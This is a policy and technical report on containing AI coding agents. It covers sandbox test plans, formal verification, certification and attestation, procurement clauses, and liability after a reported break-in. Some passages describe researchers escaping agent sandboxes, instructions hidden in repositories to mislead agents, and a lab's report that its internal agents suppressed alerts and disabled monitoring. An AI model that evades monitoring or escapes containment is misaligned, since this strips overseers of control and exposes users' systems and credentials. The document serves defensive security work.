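| Files | Reading a dummy secret in the home folder, and writing outside the repository folder | Every attempt fails, and the files outside are unchanged |
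| Egress | Contacting the permitted servers, then the tester's own server by name and by address, over TCP and UDP | Only the permitted connections work, and the tester's server records nothing |
| Credentials | Searching the sandbox for the GitHub token, then pushing to the right repository and to another one | The token is not there, and only the push to the right repository works |
| Resource limits | Exceeding the limits on memory, processes, disk space and time | The limits hold, and a neighbouring sandbox slows by no more than an agreed amount |
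| Cleanup | Leaving a marked file and a background process, then ending the job normally and by time limit | The process stops, and the next job cannot find the file |
| Logs | Making a known set of permitted and forbidden requests, then trying to change the record | The log outside the sandbox lists every request correctly |
| Usefulness | Running ordinary tasks from many different repositories | The success rate is close to the rate without the sandbox |

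The tester should attempt each forbidden action through the framework's own tools, in a shell command, and from a script that the test runner starts, because a tool-level check may cover only the first. The tester should also run the same script once without the sandbox. If, for example, an upload to the tester's server fails there too, the server may be down, and the result is inconclusive.

Testing logs requires a record that the agent cannot reach. Kuo, who works on the Agent Sandbox project, told the open infrastructure magazine Superuser that logging should be "completely out of band" because an agent's output is untrusted.

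The test plan also has to include the programs a developer usually has open outside the sandbox. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Pillar Security had got past the limits of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity while the agents technically stayed inside their sandboxes. A test of the boundary on an otherwise empty machine could have missed all of these problems.

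Scripts can test the sandbox's limits, but they cannot show how the whole system behaves when something misleads the model. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists repositories, pull requests, git histories and agents' instruction files as places where attackers hide instructions. The tester could plant harmless instructions there and record what the agent does. It would be encouraging if the model ignored them, but the sandbox should pass the scripted tests however the model behaves.

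The usefulness test is needed because a sandbox that blocked everything would do very well on most of the other tests. It requires a comparison run because some tasks fail anyway. In Tencent's trial, about 13 per cent of coding tasks failed even under plain runc. A small sample would not detect a gap like gVisor's original 1.6 percentage points. With 100 separate tasks in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of nine points. With about 10,000 in each group, that would fall to about one point, although running the same tasks in both set-ups would require fewer.

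If any forbidden action succeeds, the sandbox should fail the test, no matter how well it scores on convenience. Operators should repeat the scripted tests whenever the runtime, kernel, policy or agent changes.

### What formal verification adds

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, usually with software that checks every step of the proof. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones someone tested.

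WebAssembly's memory check, *a* + *n* ≤ *m*, where *a* is the position, *n* the length and *m* the memory size, shows the difference between testing and proof. Suppose an engine adds *a* and *n* as 32-bit numbers, which go back to zero after 4,294,967,295. For a four-byte read at the end of that range, the sum becomes a small number, and the engine wrongly allows the read. Only four of the 4.3 billion possible positions cause the error, so 300 random tests would almost certainly miss it. Nobody could prove that every permitted read stays inside the memory without first fixing those four cases.

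Verification can also cover an operating system's kernel. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel with machine-checked proofs that its code follows its specification and that the specification isolates programs from each other. Linux is thousands of times larger and changes every day, so verifying all of it would take much more work. For agent sandboxes, it makes more sense to start with small parts that isolation depends on, such as a WebAssembly compiler's memory checks or a microVM monitor's code for reading guest requests.

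Even a correct proof depends on assumptions about the hardware and software it doesn't cover. The processor has to behave as it does in the mathematical model, and attacks that read secrets through timing have often exploited effects that such models leave out. Unverified drivers, firmware and start-up code can undermine a verified kernel. If the proof is about source code, the compiler also has to translate that code correctly.

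A proof may also cover less than the buyer expects. OpenShell's policy prover can establish that a policy stays within an organisation's limits, but not that the supervisor enforces the policy. Likewise, even fully proven memory isolation would not stop an agent from pushing a password to a permitted repository.

A proof applies only to the version and configuration it describes. A standard could require any supplier that advertises a verified sandbox to publish the exact property proved, the assumptions, and a proof that others can check by machine. The operator would still need to check that it is running the verified version.

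## Certification and remote attestation

Certification lets many customers rely on one evaluation. Few buyers have the skill to test a hypervisor by attacking it, and it would be wasteful for each of them to repeat the tests for every release. Usually a laboratory does the testing, a certification body checks the results and issues the certificate, and an accreditor checks that the laboratory is competent. Each certificate has a scope, meaning the exact version and configuration that the laboratory examined, and most certificates expire.

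A certificate describes a product as it was when evaluated. To check whether a particular machine is running that product today, a customer needs signed evidence from the machine, which remote attestation provides.

### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The manufacturer writes a security target, which states what the product should protect and under what assumptions, and evaluators test the product against it. Because manufacturers might choose only easy targets, governments and expert groups write protection profiles, which set requirements for a category of products. Some certificates give an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which reflects how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product.

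In the United States, a government programme called NIAP oversees the laboratories' evaluations, validates the results and certifies the products (DoD Inspector General, 2025). NIAP reviews each certification after two years and later archives it, according to Apple's *Common Criteria (CC) certification status information*.

Each certificate covers a specific version of a product. IPA (2026), a Japanese government agency, lists certified virtualisation products including VMware ESXi 8.0 Update 3e, certified in the US in June 2025, and IBM z/VM Version 7 Release 4, certified in Italy at level 4 with an extra requirement for fixing flaws. A company running a later update of ESXi would have to check whether NIAP had extended the certificate to that update.

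NIAP's *Protection Profile for Virtualization* (2026) sets the US requirements for hypervisors. Among other things, a product must keep virtual machines separate, control requests from guests and verify the signatures on updates. The profile does not cover containers, so evaluators could not use it for runc, and probably not for gVisor.

Its assumption that users are neither hostile nor wilfully negligent looks awkward for agents, because its definition of a user includes software running inside a virtual machine. But it adds that a malicious application could act as the user, and it keeps the requirements for confining such applications. Evaluators therefore cannot ignore the hostile install script in the repository example.

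### Separation kernels and the European scheme

A separation kernel is a small kernel that divides a machine into partitions and allows only authorised information to flow between them. An agent's sandbox needs something close to this, and the US once had a demanding protection profile for separation kernels. NIAP's *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03* describes the intended use as mission-critical embedded systems.

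NIAP and the US National Security Agency (NSA) dropped the Separation Kernel Protection Profile in 2011. The NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes this to problems with cost, complexity, scale and keeping certifications up to date on complex commercial platforms. According to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), the NSA still considered separation kernels a sound design but wanted to focus on evidence about complete systems. In Europe, Furgel and Saftig later produced *Protection Profile Multiple Independent Levels of Security* (2016), which sets a minimum assurance level of 5.

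Agent sandboxes mostly run on commercial platforms. A very thorough evaluation may suit a small component that rarely changes, but it would be hard to keep current for a whole Linux server.

The EU's own certification scheme, EUCC, is based on the Common Criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) established it, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended it. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body issues a certificate with an expiry date. The certification body must also publish a report listing the version of every component, the settings used in testing and the assumptions about how customers will install the product. Where relevant, the report describes threats that the product does not counter. Manufacturers of Class II products may eventually be able to use an EUCC certificate to show conformity with the Cyber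 Resilience Act.

### How long US cryptographic validation takes

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and checks signatures. The standard does not measure isolation, but NIST publishes far more about its certification delays and patching rules than most certification bodies publish about theirs.

Accredited laboratories test each cryptographic module, then NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the evidence. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) report in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that in recent years testing and validation could take up to two years, while new versions of software modules now appear every few weeks or months. They attribute the delays to a shortage of staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documentation. A validated module stays on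 the active list for five years, according to NIST (2022).

According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, AWS's Nitro Card Security Engine module spent at least 377 days in the government's part of the FIPS 140 process. It waited 329 of those days for a review to begin, and the review and corrections took the other 48.

The queue has since shortened. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for a testing laboratory, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that about 15 people were handling them. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) included 181 modules on 26 November 2026, 173 of them by name. Only 13 of the named modules were waiting for a review to start, and nine of those had waited less than a month.

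NIST is also automating part of the work. Its new system gives laboratories a list of the evidence required for their type of module and checks submissions for gaps before a reviewer sees them. Celi and colleagues still expect a person to judge whether a submission makes sense. A similar system could speed up the certification of sandboxes, since much of the evidence, such as the results of refusal tests, is already machine-readable.

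### An urgent patch for a certified runtime

Suppose a supplier has certified version 1.0 of a microVM runtime. Someone then finds a flaw, like the 2026 one in Firecracker, that might let a guest run code on the host. The supplier fixes it within a day and releases version 1.1, but the certificate covers only 1.0.

| Choice | Known flaw | Certified status | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep version 1.0 | Still there | Kept, at least for now | An attacker uses the published flaw |
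| Install 1.1 and have it evaluated later | Fixed | Lost until the evaluation ends | The patch contains a mistake that nobody independent has looked for |
| Install 1.1 under a certified update process | Fixed | Kept, if the scheme allows it | A mistake passes the supplier's own checks, or someone steals the key that signs updates |

Under FIPS 140-3, when a validated cryptographic module is patched, the original version keeps its validation and the patched version has none. NIST calls this a dilemma for federal users, who are supposed to both patch promptly and use validated products. In *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated August 2026), NIST advises patching quickly, then having a laboratory submit the new version for expedited validation. It leaves the final decision to each organisation because it does not know that organisation's circumstances.

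NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) describes an expedited route for validating a new version of a cryptographic module that fixes a published flaw. The laboratory confirms that the supplier changed only what was necessary to fix the flaw, tests the requirements that the change affects and runs a standard set of further tests. Until the new version passes, only the flawed version is validated. After that, the flawed version normally loses its validation.

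EUCC divides changes into minor and major ones. After a minor change, the certification body writes a maintenance report and the certificate stays in force. A major change, one that might reduce the assurance behind the certificate, requires a new evaluation. The European Commission gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so the most urgent patches must go through one of the slowest procedures. This caution is reasonable, since a rushed fix in a hypervisor could easily create another vulnerability.

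US Common Criteria certificates can also be extended to cover small product updates. In March 2025, NIAP's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0* extended one from patch level 0.3 to 0.4. During an evaluation, manufacturers must apply any available supplier patch for a known flaw, according to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*.

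### Certifying the update process

EUCC already has a version of the third choice. A manufacturer can include its patch management process in the certification, and the certification report must then give the result of assessing that process. Patches released through the process come under the scheme's rules for keeping a certificate valid.

FedRAMP, the programme that reviews cloud services for US federal agencies, takes a looser approach to cryptographic modules. FedRAMP (2025) distinguishes a validated stream, which delivers only versions that have passed validation, from an update stream, which delivers the latest patches whether or not they have been validated. It generally prefers the update stream when the validated version has a known flaw, but accepts that keeping the validated version can be safer, for example if the operator has already blocked the flaw by other means. Providers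 on an update stream need to show that each major version was submitted to NIST's validation programme within six months of its release.

FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) treats update streams of validated modules much like the modules themselves. Class D services must use either a validated module or an update stream of one, Class C services should, and Class A and B services may. The exemption for updates does not cover any new encryption algorithm an update adds, because nobody has validated it.

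Certifying the update process looks like the best choice for agent sandboxes. A standard could let the supplier release an urgent fix at once if it passes the automated refusal tests the same day and goes to a laboratory within a few weeks. New features would wait for an ordinary evaluation, much as FedRAMP treats new algorithms. The assessor would check who can sign an update, which tests it must pass and how the supplier withdraws a bad one. The old version should lose its certificate after a short deadline, because otherwise operators who value the certificate would have a reason to keep running the flawed version.

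That deadline would also have to apply to operators, because some, such as those who self-host E2B, may still be running an old engine long after the supplier has patched it.

### What a hypervisor's certificate leaves out

A hypervisor's certificate remains valid even if the operator of the repository task shares the developer's home folder with the guest and opens the network to every address. NIAP's profile assumes that administrators will configure the product correctly and follow its guidance, and that nobody has tampered with the machine beforehand.

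The certificate does not cover the host's operating system, "no matter how tightly integrated" it is with the hypervisor, but it may cover components added specifically for virtualisation. It could therefore cover KVM but not the rest of the Linux kernel, on which KVM depends. The supplier must also run the tests on every product version and platform it wants to claim, except those that NIAP's guidelines treat as equivalent.

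A supervisor in a second virtual machine would probably be what NIAP calls a helper, a virtual machine that performs a service for other guests, such as scanning for viruses. The hypervisor has to isolate helpers like any other guest, but evaluators do not examine the software inside them, so a supervisor that allowed every connection would not affect the hypervisor's certificate. The supplier also could not add egress rules to the same evaluation, because products must conform exactly to the profile and NIAP does not allow combining the profile with another.

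A full sandbox would therefore need several certificates, and someone would have to check that they are compatible. For example, the supervisor's evaluators might assume that the agent has no other network route, which only the hypervisor's settings can ensure. EUCC has an established method for layered evaluation, originally developed for smart cards. A card's software runs on an already certified chip, so the software's evaluators can reuse the results of the chip's evaluation and concentrate on how the two work together. The same approach could work for a supervisor and a hypervisor, although both change far more often than a smart card does.

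When a module's validation expires, the modules that contain it can also be affected. If a cryptographic module contains another validated module and NIST moves the inner one to its historical list, the outer one may be moved too. Agencies can still use a historical module after assessing the risk, but a revoked validation no longer counts as evidence of compliance. A sandbox standard would need a similar rule so that withdrawing a hypervisor's certificate also affected the products built on it.

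### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose a company wants to give its GitHub credential to a supervisor running on a cloud provider's server, but only if the supervisor is the version it has approved. Attestation of a confidential virtual machine, such as those in Airlock, would work roughly as follows:

1. **Measurement.** When the machine starts, trusted firmware computes a cryptographic hash of its initial state, including the kernel and the options passed to it. Changing a single byte gives a different hash.
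2. **Challenge.** The verifier, a program that the company trusts, sends the machine a random number it has never used before.
3. **Signed token.** The firmware puts the measurement and the challenge into a token and signs it with a key that the hardware protects.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the token contains its own challenge. It then compares the measurement with the value it expects.
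5. **Decision.** If everything matches, the company sends the credential over an encrypted connection. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The challenge prevents a dishonest host from replaying an old token. The host might still forward the challenge to a genuine machine elsewhere and pass off the reply as its own. To prevent this, the token can also include the public key of the encrypted connection, so that only the machine that produced the token can read the credential.

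Software loaded after the start needs its own measurements. A common method keeps one running value, *m*. When a component with hash *h* loads, the firmware replaces *m* with *H*(*m* ‖ *h*), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values. The final value depends on every recorded component and on their order, and nobody can remove an earlier entry. But if the machine's own software reports what it loads, an attacker who controls that software can load something else without reporting it.

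### Linking a certificate to a running sandbox

A certification body could publish a list of the measurements of certified versions. The verifier would compare the measurement in a sandbox's token with this list, and the company would release the credential only if the version had a valid certificate. If the certification body withdrew a certificate, it would remove that version's measurement from the list, and sandboxes running it would fail their next check. Suppliers would need to get a patched version's measurement onto the list before operators installed it. Otherwise, patched sandboxes would fail the check while unpatched ones still passed.

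The evaluators would have to record the hash of the files they tested. If they reviewed only source code, someone would also need to show that the code produces those files. A different kernel option gives a different measurement even if the software is the same. The certification body could publish only a few approved combinations of software and settings.

Attestation needs to measure the layers that the design trusts. The token from a confidential virtual machine covers that machine but not the hypervisor beneath it, which the design does not trust. An ordinary microVM depends on the hypervisor, so its operator would need to measure the host from boot. NIAP's profile defines a requirement for this but does not make it mandatory, so a certified hypervisor may be unable to supply the evidence.

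A matching kernel and supervisor could still be enforcing a policy that allows every connection, so the token needs to cover the policy as well. Abdollahi and colleagues describe an earlier system, MICA, that does this for the channels between confidential virtual machines. The firmware checks each machine's policy before it opens the channels. The policy cannot change afterwards, and the attestation includes it. A verifier can examine a whole group of machines this way before giving any of them a secret. In Airlock, a verifier could confirm that the agent's machine is paired with the right supervisor.

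OpenShell's network rules are harder to attest because operators can change them while the agent is working. Either each change would have to produce a new measurement, or the attested supervisor would have to accept only rules the company had signed.

### Why a correct token can come from a compromised machine

Attestation identifies software but does not measure its quality. Version 1.0 of the microVM runtime would produce a valid token both before and after someone found its flaw. The certificate provides some evidence of quality, but only as much as the evaluation behind it.

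An attacker can exploit the flaw after the machine starts without changing the initial measurement. If the hostile install script took over the supervisor's memory an hour into the job, the verifier could send a new challenge and still receive a fresh, correctly signed token with the expected values. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore warn that attestation does not show that measured software remains uncompromised, or that an agent is honest.

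Operators can limit the damage from a compromised machine by frequently restarting machines from a measured state and issuing credentials that expire within minutes or hours. A restart removes an attacker whose code exists only in memory, although the same flaw might let the attacker back in. Attestation also depends on a trustworthy verifier with an accurate list of expected values, and on hardware that keeps its signing key secret. Someone who extracted that key could sign a token for any software.

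### Certification schemes for AI agents

Some newer schemes assess the whole service around an agent. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, requires safeguards against tool calls that exceed an agent's authority. The same year, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its AI Controls Matrix, which includes sandboxing as a control. Both schemes cover many subjects besides isolation and leave much of the choice of isolation mechanism to the company being assessed.

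A company could plausibly meet such requirements with plain runc containers, so a buyer who needs protection from hostile code would have to ask for more. Useful evidence would include the runtime's exact version, the scope of any certificate it has, and an attestation token from the machine that will hold the buyer's credentials.

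## Procurement rules and liability

Buyers can require isolation by contract, without a law that mandates it. A supplier that then fails to provide it has broken the contract, even if the wording came from a voluntary standard. The US government already buys this way, attaching security requirements to the computer systems it uses, but so far these specify little about how to isolate an agent.

### Controls that US agencies must apply

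NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of numbered security requirements, called controls, on subjects from passwords to fire protection. Federal agencies must apply it to their own systems under a law called FISMA and a mandatory standard, FIPS 200. An agency rates the harm a failure could cause as low, moderate or high, then starts from the matching list of controls, called a baseline. Private companies must apply the controls only if a contract requires it.

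| Control | What it requires | What it could mean for the repository task | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-39, process isolation | A separate execution domain for each running process | Separate memory for the shell, git and the test runner | All three |
| SC-7, boundary protection | Monitoring and control of traffic at the system's outer edge and at key points inside it | A supervisor on the sandbox's only network route | All three |
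| SC-7(5), an extension of SC-7 | No network traffic except what the organisation has allowed | Connections only to the package server and GitHub | Moderate and high |
| AC-6, least privilege | Only the access that a user or process needs for its assigned task | Write access to one folder, and a token for one repository | Moderate and high |

Process isolation (SC-39) adds almost nothing, although it sounds like the most useful of these controls. According to NIST's notes, a system can comply by giving each process its own address space, which Linux does for every program, so an agent with no sandbox would pass. An optional extension requires separation by hardware, but NIST's example is memory-management hardware, which ordinary laptops have. A buyer who put SC-39 in a contract hoping for a microVM would have no grounds for complaint if the supplier used runc.

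SC-7(5) and AC-6 would better protect the repository task, because they would stop an install script from uploading the source code to a stranger's server and limit the damage from a leaked token. However, the organisation decides where the boundary lies. If it draws one boundary around a whole data centre, an agent inside may be able to reach every other machine there.

The catalogue also has a control, SC-44, for opening suspicious attachments and running untrusted programs in isolated environments. No baseline includes it, and its main purpose is to find malware rather than to confine a program for as long as it is in use.

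NIST usually adapts the catalogue to a new technology with a control overlay. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents could, for example, require more than process isolation when the agent runs code from strangers. NIST has proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and another for groups of agents. When NIST updated *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026, both agent overlays were still proposals. It had released only one outline, for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications.

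### FedRAMP and rented sandboxes

FedRAMP's reviews apply when an agency rents its sandboxes as a cloud service. Other agencies can reuse a review's result, but each still decides whether to accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP's traditional baselines take their controls from SP 800-53, so SC-39 is no stricter under FedRAMP. An assessor might object to a service that ran different customers' agents on one kernel, but would have to base the objection on other controls.

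A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, started in 2025. Under it, providers show results, with automated evidence where possible, instead of describing every control at length. One of its goals is a design that limits how far an attacker can move from a compromised component. This goal is closer to what an agent's buyer needs, and it leaves the choice of technology to the provider. Neither route covers sandbox software that an agency installs on its own laptops.

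### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 through its AI centre, CAISI. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: supporting industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols for agents, and researching agent security and identity. The initiative's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes its guidelines as voluntary.

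CAISI had already asked the public in January for information on agent security. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asks what technical methods could constrain an agent's access to the environment in which it acts, a question that bears directly on sandboxes.

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reported more than 80 substantive replies to the request in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. Respondents most often recommended least privilege, isolation and controls on the agent while it runs. Most wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than start a new one. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines over containers because containers share the host's kernel. Anthropic (2026) warned that overly prescriptive rules could lock in particular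 designs before anyone knows which work best. It wanted safeguards to depend on what an agent can reach, with fewer for a coding assistant in a sandbox than for an agent that can change live systems. Both companies sell agents and would have to follow whatever NIST recommended.

NIST published its summary of the replies in the spring. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. The later publications mostly deal with other subjects. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers how to identify agents, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a November draft, defines terms for attacks on AI and ways to reduce them.

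The closest NIST has come to specifying isolation is an October document written with the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Its title, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), follows an executive order of 29 September that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The technical controls it recommends include:

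- giving agents only the access they need for their tasks
- using infrastructure once and then discarding it, where possible
- limiting network access, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and routing it through a monitored gateway
- assuming that agents will often find and exploit flaws and misconfigurations

These controls cover much of what a supervisor and a disposable sandbox do, but they specify no isolation technology or minimum boundary strength. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though the agencies add that it may also suit those that deploy them. An agency buying a coding agent could make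 parts of the guidance binding on the supplier by copying them into the contract.

### Purchasing rules in the US and Britain

The White House budget office set the general rules for federal AI purchases in memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers issues such as competition, data rights and dependence on a single supplier, but leaves the isolation of agents to each contract.

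The Pentagon's rules are stricter, but they are meant to protect information rather than contain agents. Contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet SP 800-171, a shorter list drawn from the same NIST catalogue, and the Pentagon checks this through its CMMC programme. Microsoft's *Securing AI in the Defense Industrial Base* notes that contractors are adopting autonomous agents while they still have to meet both SP 800-171 and CMMC. The version of SP 800-171 that CMMC uses includes least privilege and blocking network traffic by default. It omits process isolation because NIST expected companies to have it anyway.

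In the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to include it in its contracting rules. That framework would be an obvious place to set isolation requirements for agents.

False statements about such requirements can be expensive. In 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle US government claims about its cybersecurity. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 for compliance with SP 800-171, but an outside consultant later put the score at minus 142. A supplier that falsely told an agency its agents ran in isolated sandboxes could face similar claims.

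Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations in August 2026 to sandbox their agents and tightly control their access (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). This is advice, not a purchasing rule, but many central government contracts do require Cyber Essentials, a certificate that covers five basic subjects, such as firewalls and security updates. The NCSC's cloud security principles, which British public bodies use when choosing cloud services, are more relevant to agents. Under one of them, a malicious or compromised customer should not be able to affect another customer's service or data. A buyer could apply this principle to agents by treating every sandbox as a possibly compromised customer.

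### Two versions of one clause

Suppose a public agency wants a company to run the repository task for it, including the push to GitHub. The shortest useful clause would name a technology:

> The supplier shall run every task of the agent in a microVM.

The second version states outcomes and the evidence for them:

> 1. Programs that the agent runs, and any programs they start, can change files only in the repository folder. They can connect only to the package server and the GitHub repository listed in Annex A.
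> 2. The sandbox contains no password, key or token that works outside it.
> 3. No single flaw in the kernel or runtime that these programs use directly is enough to control the host or reach another customer's data.
> 4. After each task, the supplier deletes everything in the sandbox except the log and the changes the agency has approved.
> 5. The supplier runs the tests in Annex B before the service starts and after every change to the runtime, kernel or policy. It gives the agency the results, the exact versions and settings, and a log recorded outside the sandbox. The agency may repeat the tests on the live service without notice.
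> 6. The supplier reports any failure of points 1 to 4 within 72 hours, whatever caused it.

Point 3 would rule out plain runc for hostile code. MicroVMs and gVisor would normally meet it, and a WebAssembly engine running in its own tightly restricted process could too.

Point 6 avoids the usual definitions of an incident because each leaves out some cases. Anthropic argues that the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which centres on actions "without lawful authority", may not fit an agent that does harm within its permissions. The definition also covers violations of security policy, so the gap is narrower than Anthropic suggests, but an agent can still cause harm in ways no policy mentions. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a "control incident" as an agent acting without instruction from anyone, which excludes prompt injection. A supplier could use either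 definition to justify not reporting a failed sandbox.

| | Naming "microVM" | Outcomes with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Quick to check for anyone who can inspect the host | Scripts can test points 1, 2 and 4, but point 3 needs a design review or a skilled attack test |
| Cost | Low for suppliers that already use microVMs, high for the others | Test equipment and staff time on both sides, repeated after every relevant change |
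| Room for new designs | None until the parties change the contract | Any design that meets the six points |
| Ease of gaming | Easy, because most of the protection depends on settings the clause does not mention | Harder, although a supplier can tune its service to tests it has seen |

A procurement rule that only requires a microVM would not limit shared folders or network access, and neither does a hypervisor's certificate. A supplier could run a hundred customers' containers inside one microVM and still claim to comply. The term "microVM" is also open to dispute, because QEMU, a large general-purpose monitor, has a machine type called "microvm".

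A supplier could cheat on the longer version in a different way, by keeping one carefully configured machine for tests and running ordinary jobs on another. The agency's right to test the live service without notice makes this risky for the supplier, especially if the agency changes its dummy secrets and test addresses each time. For point 3, though, most agencies would probably have to rely on a certificate or pay a laboratory.

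A buyer can combine the two approaches by stating the outcomes and listing designs that count as meeting point 3. The list might include a current version of Firecracker with its jailer, or gVisor with host networking turned off, as long as the supplier installs security fixes within a week. Suppliers with other designs could qualify by producing their own evidence. England's building regulations similarly state what a building must achieve, and official documents describe common ways of achieving it, but a builder can choose another. For a small contract, where outcome tests would cost more than the work is worth, an agency could reasonably name a microVM and add only the file, network and credential limits.

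### What the clause costs a small supplier

Most of the cost of proving isolation is fixed. If the tests and paperwork cost $40,000 a year, that is 8 per cent of annual sales for a supplier that sells $500,000 and 0.08 per cent for one that sells $50 million. A small company may also have nobody who can answer a buyer's questions about kernels.

In the replies to NIST, only ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned directly that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam take the concern seriously but do not think it is a major problem yet, because the replies came from companies at many layers of the market and no single firm dominated any layer. They worry more about the choice of a standard design, which would favour companies whose products already match it. For instance, a rule requiring virtual machines would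 suit Cognition better than a company that had built its service on gVisor.

Buyers can reduce the burden without accepting weaker isolation. They could publish the Annex B tests as free software, so that each supplier does not have to write its own. They could also accept evidence from the company that runs the underlying sandbox, as a service built on a FedRAMP-reviewed cloud can already reuse part of that cloud's assessment. The small supplier would then have to test only its own settings, such as the list of permitted servers. An agent that works on public code with no credentials may need only the scripted tests.

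### California's suit against OpenAI

Liability gives companies a reason to isolate their agents even when no buyer asks for it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports two main allegations. One is that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, which put the public at risk and made the company a "public nuisance" under state law. The other is that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones.

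*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices. The state also describes the break-in as one of "80 known incidents", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). The complaint refers to OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the court accepts that report as relevant, the case could depend partly on whether OpenAI kept its monitoring out of the agents' reach.

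OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the incident and its strengthened safeguards. OpenAI says it takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on practical safety standards for the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

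The Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states on 4 August, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to the company on 24 August over what the office called a lack of oversight and adequate safeguards.

### How a voluntary standard could affect a court case

In an ordinary negligence case, a court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard can help it decide. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect any NIST standard for agents to become a benchmark in such cases. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises clients that NIST's frameworks, though not binding, often influence regulators and purchasing standards.

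A company can be liable even if it followed common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most of the industry did not supply radios. That reasoning could weaken an argument that other AI labs had the same problem. Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, told Congress in October that the leading companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests. According to Johnson, NIST, NSA and CISA advise against relying on AI monitors alone. Their guidance appeared three months after the break-in, so it is poor evidence of what was reasonable in July. The replies to NIST's request would be better evidence, because companies had been recommending isolation since March.

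California's claims are about public nuisance and deception rather than negligence, so a standard would matter in other ways. A judge who ordered OpenAI to improve its safeguards would need to define what counts as an improvement, and could use a standard's terms to do so. For the deception claim, a public promise to meet a precise standard would be much easier to check than a general promise to be safe. Being easier to check could also discourage companies from making the precise promise.

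A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they reasonably follow a recognised security framework, such as SP 800-53. This gives them a reason to adopt a framework without requiring them to, and the law does not name a technology. A similar law for agents could reward containment outcomes, but it would work only if the frameworks it recognised contained real isolation requirements. Under the current SP 800-53, a company could claim credit for process isolation that every operating system already provides.

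### What insurers could ask for

Insurers could encourage isolation before anything goes wrong by charging less for agents that meet a standard or refusing to cover those that do not. Some insurers may instead exclude AI altogether. Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) cites a wave of these exclusions as evidence that infrastructure controls alone are not enough, because a technically secure agent can still behave harmfully. The Box Commons builds credentials for agent safety, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the point is correct, since an agent can leak a password through a push it is permitted to make.

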